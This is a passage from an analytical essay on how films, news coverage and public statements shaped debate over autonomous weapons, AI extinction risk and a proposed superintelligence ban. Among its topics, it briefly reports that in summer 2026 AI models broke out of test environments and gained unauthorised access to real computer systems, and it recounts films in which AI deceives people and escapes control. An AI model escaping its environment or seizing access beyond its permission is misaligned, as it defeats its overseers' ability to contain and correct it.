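Support for a ban treaty has probably widened. Russell counted 30 countries in favour in early 2022, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 in November 2026. The two figures aren't comparable, because JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one, which is a looser test. There is also no way to tell what the films contributed, because diplomats had been meeting for years before the first one and drones became common in real wars after it.

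The main obstacle was a lack of support from key governments, even though most people favoured a ban, as had happened with the nuclear freeze. Russell cites a poll in which 61% of adults across 28 countries supported one. He had hoped to persuade governments by appealing to national self-interest, but he suspected that American and British officials cared more about keeping their military advantage. In 2022 he wrote that policy advocacy, public outreach and talks among experts had all produced little progress, and he suggested moving to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto.

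### Do "killer robots" frighten people?

Opponents of a ban often say that campaigners are exploiting fears that come from films. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this in a survey experiment, which they published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority, a political science site.

Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which hit science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered the film questions before the weapons questions, so that they would have the films in mind, and the rest answered them afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

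Neither the label nor the reminder of the films made a significant difference. Carpenter had found the same about the label in an earlier survey, although she thought it affected how the media covered the campaign. When people explained in their own words why they opposed the weapons, they gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

Carpenter and Young found that people who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they answered the film questions first. This held only for the most devoted fans. It's also the least secure result, because fans may differ from everyone else in other ways, such as how closely they follow technology. The effect of question order among fans does come from a randomized comparison, but only within a small part of the sample.

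The two null results are more reliable, but they have limits. With about 500 people in each half, the survey could easily have missed a difference of less than six percentage points. Participants weren't shown any films, and The Terminator had been famous for more than thirty years, so people in both halves had grown up with it or heard of it. The experiment shows that reminding Americans of killer robots does little to their views, but it can't show what those views would be if Hollywood had never made the films.

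*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people readier to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their political trust or sense of political efficacy. In the studies of *JFK* and *The Day After*, by contrast, viewers seemed to feel more helpless. One possible reason for the difference is that the heroes of dystopian stories often fight back, so the audience sees a response as well as a threat. *Slaughterbots* shows less of a response, since the people in it mostly run.

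### Familiar picture or fantasy

For more than half a century, commercial films have shown AI escaping human control. In 2001: A Space Odyssey (1968), a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. Skynet starts a nuclear war in the Terminator films. The robot in Ex Machina (2014) charms a young programmer into helping it escape, then leaves him locked inside. In Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One (2023), a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine by deceiving its crew.

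Trippenbach and colleagues make the two usual claims about such films. They say the films give people familiar reference points for imagining a loss of control, but also that serious debate gets mixed up with heroes and robot armies, so a takeover seems to belong with "superhero villains".

The first claim is easy to believe. A campaigner who wants to explain how a machine might resist being shut down can point to a scene in *2001* that millions of people know. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), members of American focus groups brought up *2001*, *The Terminator* and *Mission: Impossible* themselves after hearing about a real incident. Surveys have also found that science fiction viewing predicts attitudes to AI, but they have the same selection problem as Carpenter and Young's work on fans.

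The best evidence for the second claim is what officials said to Russell. The Defense Department official thought he had dealt with the risk by ruling out Skynet, and the Russian ambassador used "science fiction" as a reason to stop discussing the subject. Scharre also called Slaughterbots "very much science fiction", though Russell had made it to get away from the Terminator. But these are three people experienced in arguing about weapons, and the ambassador's government opposed a treaty anyway. Their comments show that "science fiction" is a handy insult, but not that films make the public complacent. Carpenter and Young's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do. If the words "killer robots" had made people dismiss the weapons as fantasy, opposition should have fallen among people who read those words, but the researchers found no significant change.

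Films may do more harm by giving people the wrong details. The host of a Council on Foreign Relations podcast remarked that films such as The Matrix and Ex Machina lead people to imagine machines turning on their creators. Scharre replied that the real change in weapons was in where the human is involved. For autonomous weapons, Skynet depicts the wrong problem. It is closer to what campaigners about existential risk worry about, but their argument doesn't need a machine that is conscious or hates anyone. A viewer who thinks it does can reject the whole argument by pointing out that software has no feelings.

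### Two presidents and two films

Joe Biden's response to the 2023 Mission: Impossible film is one of two well-documented cases of a president reacting to a film about a dangerous computer. The Associated Press reported in October 2023 that Biden had watched it at Camp David, the presidential retreat, before he signed an executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed didn't say that the film led to the order, although several writers have since treated it as the origin. Biden had joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film reached cinemas, so at most it made him more concerned about something his staff were already working on.

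The case of Ronald Reagan and *WarGames* is stronger. In that film, released a few months before *The Day After* aired, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's history of cyber warfare, *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983 and a few days later asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether it could really happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

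Unlike Biden, Reagan asked a question because of the film, WarGames, and the review that followed led to a policy directive. It helped that his staff could check the question within a week. The directive was about protecting computers from intruders, and it did not address the film's other danger, a machine that controlled the missiles and could not tell a game from a war.

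## News coverage of extinction warnings

Real warnings about AI had been in the news for months by the time Joe Biden watched the Mission: Impossible film in 2023. An open letter in March, a famous scientist's departure from Google in early May and a one-sentence statement at the end of that month did the most to make human extinction a general news story. News coverage gave campaigners a large audience at almost no cost, but less control than a film would have, because reporters decided which risks to put in the headline and whom to ask for a reply.

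### Three warnings in ten weeks

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wrote about propaganda and lost jobs as well as losing control of civilisation. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) puts the total at more than 30,000 experts, though anyone could sign online. The letter gave reporters familiar names, a demand with a specific time frame, and the obvious question of whether each company would stop, though none did.

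The story of Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google was about one person, who had helped invent the methods behind modern AI and left so that he could speak freely about the risks. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton told The New York Times he used to think general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner. Readers could see that an expert had changed his mind and given up a job to say so, without having to follow an argument about how AI might kill anyone.

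On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, which called "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Reporters could quote the whole text and point to the contradiction of company heads warning about their own products. CNN (2023) told readers of its media newsletter that "it doesn't get more straightforward and urgent than that". Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, compared the signatories to the atomic scientists who warned about the bomb. He also named bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as urgent risks, though the statement did not mention them.

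The comparison with nuclear war made the statement quotable but also gave people something to disagree with. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, and many of them named nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Another 23.4% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it was not a threat yet. Some of these people may have wanted action on AI but disagreed with ranking it alongside nuclear war. Only 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction, similar to what Carpenter and Young had found for autonomous weapons.

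### How much of the news was about extinction

News about AI became more alarming in this period. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. The researchers used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, and the share of labels for warnings tripled.

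Two people then read 400 sentences containing language of danger, half from before the release and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Vague threats, in which a writer calls AI dangerous without saying how, roughly doubled to about 30%.

It is hard to credit the pause letter and Hinton with this change because ChatGPT came out in the same six months. The collection also stopped the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the increase to specific abuses such as fraud, which an article can cover in alarming terms without mentioning extinction.

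A larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), separated extinction from other harms. It gathered English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 that reported at least one harm from AI. An OpenAI model sorted the harms into categories, and an article could fall into several.

| Type of harm | Share of articles reporting any harm |
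|---|---|
| Societal, including job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including mental health and over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Allaham and colleagues collected 42,853 articles about AI. Economic harms alone appeared in 25.3% of the articles that reported harm, more than three times as many as existential harms. Extinction or loss of control appeared in fewer than 3% of all the articles collected.

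The exact figures are uncertain. The model put about 15% of 1,060 harms in a plainly wrong category when the researchers checked it against their own sorting. They also could not collect most articles behind paywalls. Errors of that size could move the existential figure by a few points but could hardly close the gap with societal harms. A bigger weakness is that the method counts a front-page story and a passing mention equally, so extinction may have taken up more than 7% of readers' attention.

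Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles compared with 6.8%. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers reported that when American outlets on the right covered failures of AI safety, they tended to write about extinction or loss of control, while those on the left wrote about unreliable chatbots with crude safeguards. The researchers drew this impression from examples, and outlets on the right supplied only about 6% of the American articles.

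News coverage did not become more alarmed everywhere. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*, a study of 1,466 news items, describes a shift from concern to optimism after ChatGPT's release.

### Who was quoted

Reporters relied heavily on the technology industry for their sources. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews the research for the Reuters Institute at Oxford. In a 2018 study of British news, nearly 60% of articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage of AI was largely positive. This is evidence against the common complaint among technologists that journalists are obsessed with killer robots.

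Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found an even stronger tilt toward industry in The New York Times. In a sample of its articles from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, while only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society groups. The Times called people from the industry "AI experts" but introduced a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

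Neither study counted who was quoted about extinction specifically, but their results may help explain why the 2023 warnings were so widely covered. Hinton and the company heads were the kind of people technology reporters already called. A campaigner against biased algorithms, or someone an algorithm had harmed, was much less likely to be in a reporter's contacts.

### The charge that doom distracts

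Some critics thought extinction was getting far too much attention. In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A week later The Washington Post called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who compared belief in it to a religion. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American. Critics also pointed out that talk of all-powerful future machines suits AI companies because it draws attention away from the harm their products already do.

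Politicians also took up the objection. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The Lords wanted attention on nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material, though they did not rule out a catastrophe. The article argues that people in poorer countries have the most to lose when rich countries treat extinction as the most important risk, because they are already suffering harms that rich countries ignore.

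This objection assumes that attention is limited, so extinction can only gain attention if other topics lose it. That is true of a newspaper's front page but less obviously true of readers. A story about rogue AI might distract them from other problems with AI, or it might make them more suspicious of AI in general, including the software that screens job applicants. Both reactions are plausible, so researchers had to test which one occurs.

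### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran that test in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They let each person take part only once and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

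The researchers assigned participants at random to one of these groups:

- The existential group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat.
- The immediate group read five about harms that AI was already causing.
- The positive group read five about AI's benefits.
- The control group read no headlines.

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the headlines each group read would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

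Participants then rated existential harms, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause each one or be capable of causing it. The researchers decided that this "capability" question mixed likelihood with impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Participants in Study 3 answered all three questions.

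The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The last column therefore gives P values that they adjusted for the number of tests. A value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
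| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
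| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was modest. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, the same as if 28 people in every 100 had moved up one point and the rest had stayed where they were.

If the distraction objection were right about readers, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. Most rose slightly, and the only significant change was an increase. The exception was in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. That drop only just missed the threshold for significance, so it deserves to be taken seriously. But it disappeared in Study 3, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Going by its published P value, Study 3's estimate has a margin of error of about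 0.3 points either way, which leaves room for a fall of at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

In every group of Study 3, people also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes participants as "much more worried" about present risks. That wording goes a little beyond the ratings, because participants expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened.

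The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people dismiss bias or job loss. They are weaker evidence about what people prioritize when they have to choose, because the main results come from ratings, although the first two studies also included ranking questions and a petition.

Participants also answered immediately after reading five headlines, which is very little compared with months of news. By February 2024, the control group had lived through a year of real news stories about extinction. If those stories had already distracted people, the experiments could have detected only the further distraction caused by five more headlines.

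### Journalists, funders and legislators

The critics of 2023 were often less concerned about readers than about institutions. A survey of the public cannot show how editors assign a limited number of reporters or how foundations divide a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result. It contrasts that result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can cause documented harms to be overlooked.

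Extinction warnings certainly reached the people who set those agendas. Officials had discussed the subject in the White House and Downing Street by the time the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Nobody knows how they would otherwise have spent that time. Comparing grants and hearings before and after the spring of 2023 would be the best way to check whether work on present harms shrank or just grew more slowly than work on extinction. Allaham and colleagues found that present harms still dominated news coverage up to October 2024, though their figures can't show which stories editors turned down.

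Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, said when the experiments came out that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, about campaign groups as well as readers. He thought groups campaigning on ethics and on safety had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. He is well informed and has no obvious reason to favour this conclusion, but he did not measure the effect.

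Donors can also affect coverage directly by paying reporters. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, attacks the Tarbell fellowship, which pays journalists' salaries for up to two years while they cover AI in newsrooms such as NBC News, Time and The Guardian. It calls the resulting coverage apocalyptic. A fair test would compare the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat.

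### September 2026

The first wave of stories faded, although warnings continued, including a 2025 statement against superintelligence signed by many famous people. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy asked why everyone had stopped talking about the apocalypse. People had got used to AI at work and at school, and were using it for everyday tasks such as planning their children's birthday parties.

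On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon posted his resignation from Anthropic on X, where it passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with the views for two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

Evan Hubinger's public agreement explained part of the difference, but the news had also changed. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Many Americans were already angry about data centres and electricity bills. Lichtenberg adds a less flattering possibility, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen as easily with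 a false warning as with a true one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

The escapes gave reporters a real event to cite alongside the prediction, something they had lacked in 2023. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the escapes in its third paragraph. Journalists also paid more attention to how the harm would come about. The day after the resignation, Axios published an explainer on the main ways AI could lead to catastrophe, and GDN Online wrote that Hubinger "did not spell out" how AI might wipe people out.

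Several journalists wanted evidence from Coxon. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that he had produced no emails or screenshots, named no project to shut down and proposed no law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not really a whistleblower, because he had revealed nothing secret about either company. But Forlini credited him for surrendering his Anthropic shares, which countered the suspicion that he stood to gain from the publicity.

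Reporters also examined Coxon himself. In CNN's *'Gambling with our lives'*, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman called him "relatively junior" and placed him in a long line of departures over safety. They also reported Hubinger's follow-up post, in which he pointed to Anthropic's own assessment that its current models posed little danger of this kind. CNN's newsletter had been far less guarded about the 2023 statement, though its signatories were also far more eminent than Coxon. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, still thought the press had been too kind, and complained that national coverage left out how briefly he had worked at Anthropic.

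Some of the reporting was careless with numbers. Gold and colleagues wrote that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at under 10%. He had put it above 10%, in a post quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. The Associated Press wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people, but that was the number of views.

It would take a content analysis to show how typical these articles were, but the complaint in them differs from the one Nature's editors made in 2023. Cheng (2026), in *'Will AI Kill Us All?' Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, wanted less debate about extinction and more about who oversees the companies that build the models. Forlini objected that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. A friend of hers, an arts reporter, had asked in a group chat what she thought about "the impending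 AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Coxon appealed mainly to researchers inside the laboratories. Other people on social media suggested that everyone else should call their legislators.

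## The 2025 superintelligence statement and its famous signatories

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a 30-word statement against superintelligence, signed by hundreds of prominent people. The best-known signatories of its 2023 pause letter came from technology. The new list also included Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and two of Donald Trump's media allies, one of them Steve Bannon, because the institute wanted to reach people outside AI research, as The Independent's *Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Will.i.am join unlikely alliance* reported.

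### The two conditions

The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They wanted it to last until there is both broad agreement among scientists that the work can go ahead "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that would be far better than any human at "essentially all cognitive tasks". But the statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, or whether a poll, an election or a legislative vote would show public buy-in. It also names no country or body to enforce the prohibition. "Development" may be the hardest word to turn into law. Companies train increasingly capable general models and then find out what each one can do, so a law would have to stop them at some point before superintelligence, and the signatories did not suggest where.

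Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who was then the institute's president, left these questions open on purpose. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, he compared the statement to early demands for laws against child pornography. He argued that legislators worked out who counted as a child only after most people had agreed that some kind of ban was necessary.

Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require "adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. Tegmark made a similar point, comparing the proposal to the rule that American companies cannot sell medicines until regulators have approved them.

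This describes the first condition quite well but not the second, because a drug can win approval without being popular. Drug companies are also allowed to develop a medicine before they have shown that it is safe, whereas the signatories wanted to prohibit development. Tegmark himself wrote about building the political will "to ban unsafe/unwanted superintelligence". The proposal is most accurately described as a ban with conditions for lifting it.

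### Who signed and who refused

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, headed the list. The other signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the musicians will.i.am, Kate Bush and Grimes, and the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The American political figures who signed included Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.

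Reports from launch day give different totals because people kept signing. Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban* counted more than 700 people, and Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* counted more than 1,300. Within days the conservative group Turning Point USA reported over 29,000, and by the end of October the Center for AI Safety put the figure at more than 50,000, well above the total for the pause letter. But even if all 50,000 had been Americans, they would have been only about one in 5,000 American adults.

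None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed, though Tegmark says he invited the chief executive of every American company at the frontier of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence about extinction, which committed them to nothing specific. Gizmodo noted that the new statement's website quoted both men, along with Elon Musk and the White House's AI adviser David Sacks, although none of the four had signed it.

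Tegmark wrote that someone at one of the top companies would have signed the statement but feared for his career. Tegmark offered to collect conditional promises, so that people could sign only if, say, ten colleagues did too. An OpenAI employee replied that nobody there should feel intimidated, and that as far as he knew, colleagues who had backed a California AI safety bill had felt no pushback. He himself would not sign because he disagreed with the statement.

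### Royals in the headlines

The institute's launch release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, named the scientists Bengio and Hinton first and began its quotations with Bengio's. Harry and Meghan appeared well down the page, described as "digital safety advocates".

Editors often reversed this order. Of 13 headlines about the statement in English-language outlets, eight named Harry or Meghan. One, Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), named a scientist, and two more referred to scientists as a group, as "Nobel laureates" or "godfathers of AI". Thirteen headlines are too few to represent the world's press, but they show what some editors thought would attract readers.

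Editors had a large say in which signatories to feature, as the headlines given to one Associated Press report show. An Irish site ran O'Brien's report as *Harry and Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Fortune's *Prince Harry*, the magazine's index of stories about him, lists it under a headline that adds Bannon, Steve Wozniak and the words "before it destroys the world". CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* named nobody in the headline, but the article began with Harry and didn't mention Hinton and Bengio until the eighth paragraph. The Independent's article named Kate Bush but neither scientist.

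The royal names probably brought in readers who would have skipped a story about computer scientists. On Fortune's index, the AI story is listed directly above one about a dispute at a charity Harry co-founded, so people following him for other reasons could have found it. They would already have had opinions about him. Nobody appears to have measured how many people read past the headline, or whether Harry's name made the warning more convincing.

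Long lists of famous names can also confuse people. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), the radio host Marco Werman told Tegmark that Obama had signed. Obama had not, but Rice, who served in his administration, had.

### Permission to say it

The statement's purpose, according to its preamble, is to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does too. Suppose six of the ten members of a legislative committee would like to stop superintelligence, but none of them raises it because each thinks the others would laugh. Then they see a list with an admiral, Bannon and Rice on it. Any of the six can now bring up the subject without looking like a crank, even though none of them has changed their mind.

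Tegmark thought the pause letter had worked by making it respectable to express a worry that people had been hiding. Now he wanted to go further, and told the Associated Press that it was important to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in. He cited human cloning as a precedent. He told The World that cloning could have made someone a great deal of money, but scientists and the public found it disgusting, and governments eventually banned it. The comparison is encouraging for campaigners, but it overstates their chances, since several of the world's richest companies never competed to achieve cloning.

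The institute published a poll alongside the statement to show that the public already agreed. It found that 64% of American adults thought superintelligence should be developed only once scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or never. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* split this into 30% who said never and 34% who wanted proof of safety first. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which doesn't follow, because people who oppose unregulated development may still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

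The 64% figure supports half of the theory, that many people already held the view. The other half is that they kept quiet because they thought their view was unusual. To test this second half, a pollster would have to ask people how many others they think agree with them, but the figures in the launch release covered only people's own opinions.

The mix of left and right had a separate purpose, which was to keep voters from associating the cause with one party, since supporters of the other may then reject it for that reason alone. CBS News reported that the institute included Bannon and Beck to appeal to Trump's movement while his White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. Their names made it harder for Republicans to dismiss the statement as a Democratic project, and Rice's name discouraged Democrats from dismissing it as a Republican one.

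But others on the American right disagree with Bannon. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science policy office, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

### The objections

Prince Harry and most of the other famous signatories have no special knowledge of how AI works, so their signatures aren't evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous. Evidence on that question has to come from experts such as Hinton, Bengio and Russell, and from the many who disagree with them. The celebrities' lack of expertise matters less for the second condition. Whether people want superintelligence isn't a technical question, and a singer is as entitled to answer it as a professor. But the signatories aren't a representative sample of the public, because the institute chose whom to invite.

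Critics who followed AI policy closely focused on the statement's vagueness. The blogger thezvi followed the online argument in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thought that any practical version of the prohibition "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that stopping every country from building superintelligence would take some kind of global authority, and that an authority with that much power might be worse than the risk.

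The writer Scott Alexander answered that people can first establish that they care about a goal and work out the plan later. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners demanded an end to child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement. Ball's argument is stronger, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, but there is no agreed test for whether a model is about to become superintelligent.

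Ball also said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to holding back until someone proved it safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball.

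The OpenAI employee who declined to sign had a more practical fear, that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy, when he thought safety depended on companies and countries being open about their work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one attempt to supply the missing detail. It sets out an agreement between governments that could postpone superintelligence for decades, with verification to catch cheating, and concedes that this could expose sensitive information.

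The public buy-in condition kept at least one person from signing. A commenter on Tegmark's post had signed the 2023 sentence about extinction and would gladly have signed a statement with only the scientific condition. But he didn't trust polls or referendums to decide something so important, and cited Brexit as a warning. He added that free speech and free markets might never have survived a popularity test.

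Most people also risked little by signing. Musk is the best example, because he signed the pause letter in March 2023 and founded his own AI company the same month. A film star who signs risks perhaps a few hostile comments. Someone who works at an AI company could risk more, and the chief executives' refusals suggest that the new wording would have committed them to something the 2023 sentence did not. Those refusals are better evidence that signing meant a real commitment than 50,000 signatures from people who risked little.

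### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the institute brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. The organisers kept the meeting so secret that guests learned who else was coming only when they walked in, according to The Verge's article, reposted by the Institute for Family Studies as *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives.

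The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a list of 33 principles published on 4 March. More than 40 organisations support it, including the American Federation of Teachers, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio, Russell and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader also endorsed it.

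Organisations such as unions can offer a campaign members, staff and regular dealings with legislators, which celebrities can't. But getting them to agree required a much broader list of demands. One of the 33 principles repeats the 2025 statement's prohibition and both its conditions almost word for word. The other 32 cover matters such as chatbots that form emotional attachments with children, labels for AI-generated content, and prison for executives in the worst cases. A teachers' union could join out of concern for children, and an actors' union out of concern for jobs, without either having a settled view on extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer likewise noted that the institute's new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Signatories agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles, so nobody had to accept all 33.

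The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that the institute tested the principles in February by asking 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements. The most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI, won 83%, though it would be hard to write an opposing statement that many people would prefer.

A shared opponent helped hold the coalition together. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, quotes Anthony Aguirre, by then the institute's president, calling the movement "an immune response to Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans". That language can unite Bannon's listeners with trade unionists, but it may put off the people who build AI. One signatory of the 2025 statement complained that the institute's email the next day was headed "Let's take our future back from Big Tech", which he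 thought would alienate undecided employees at large technology companies.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban. Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, and almost every detail they set out in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* differs from the 2025 statement.

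| | 2025 statement | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |
| When the ban ends | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Never |
| Other advanced AI | Not covered | A pause until a new regulator has written safety rules |
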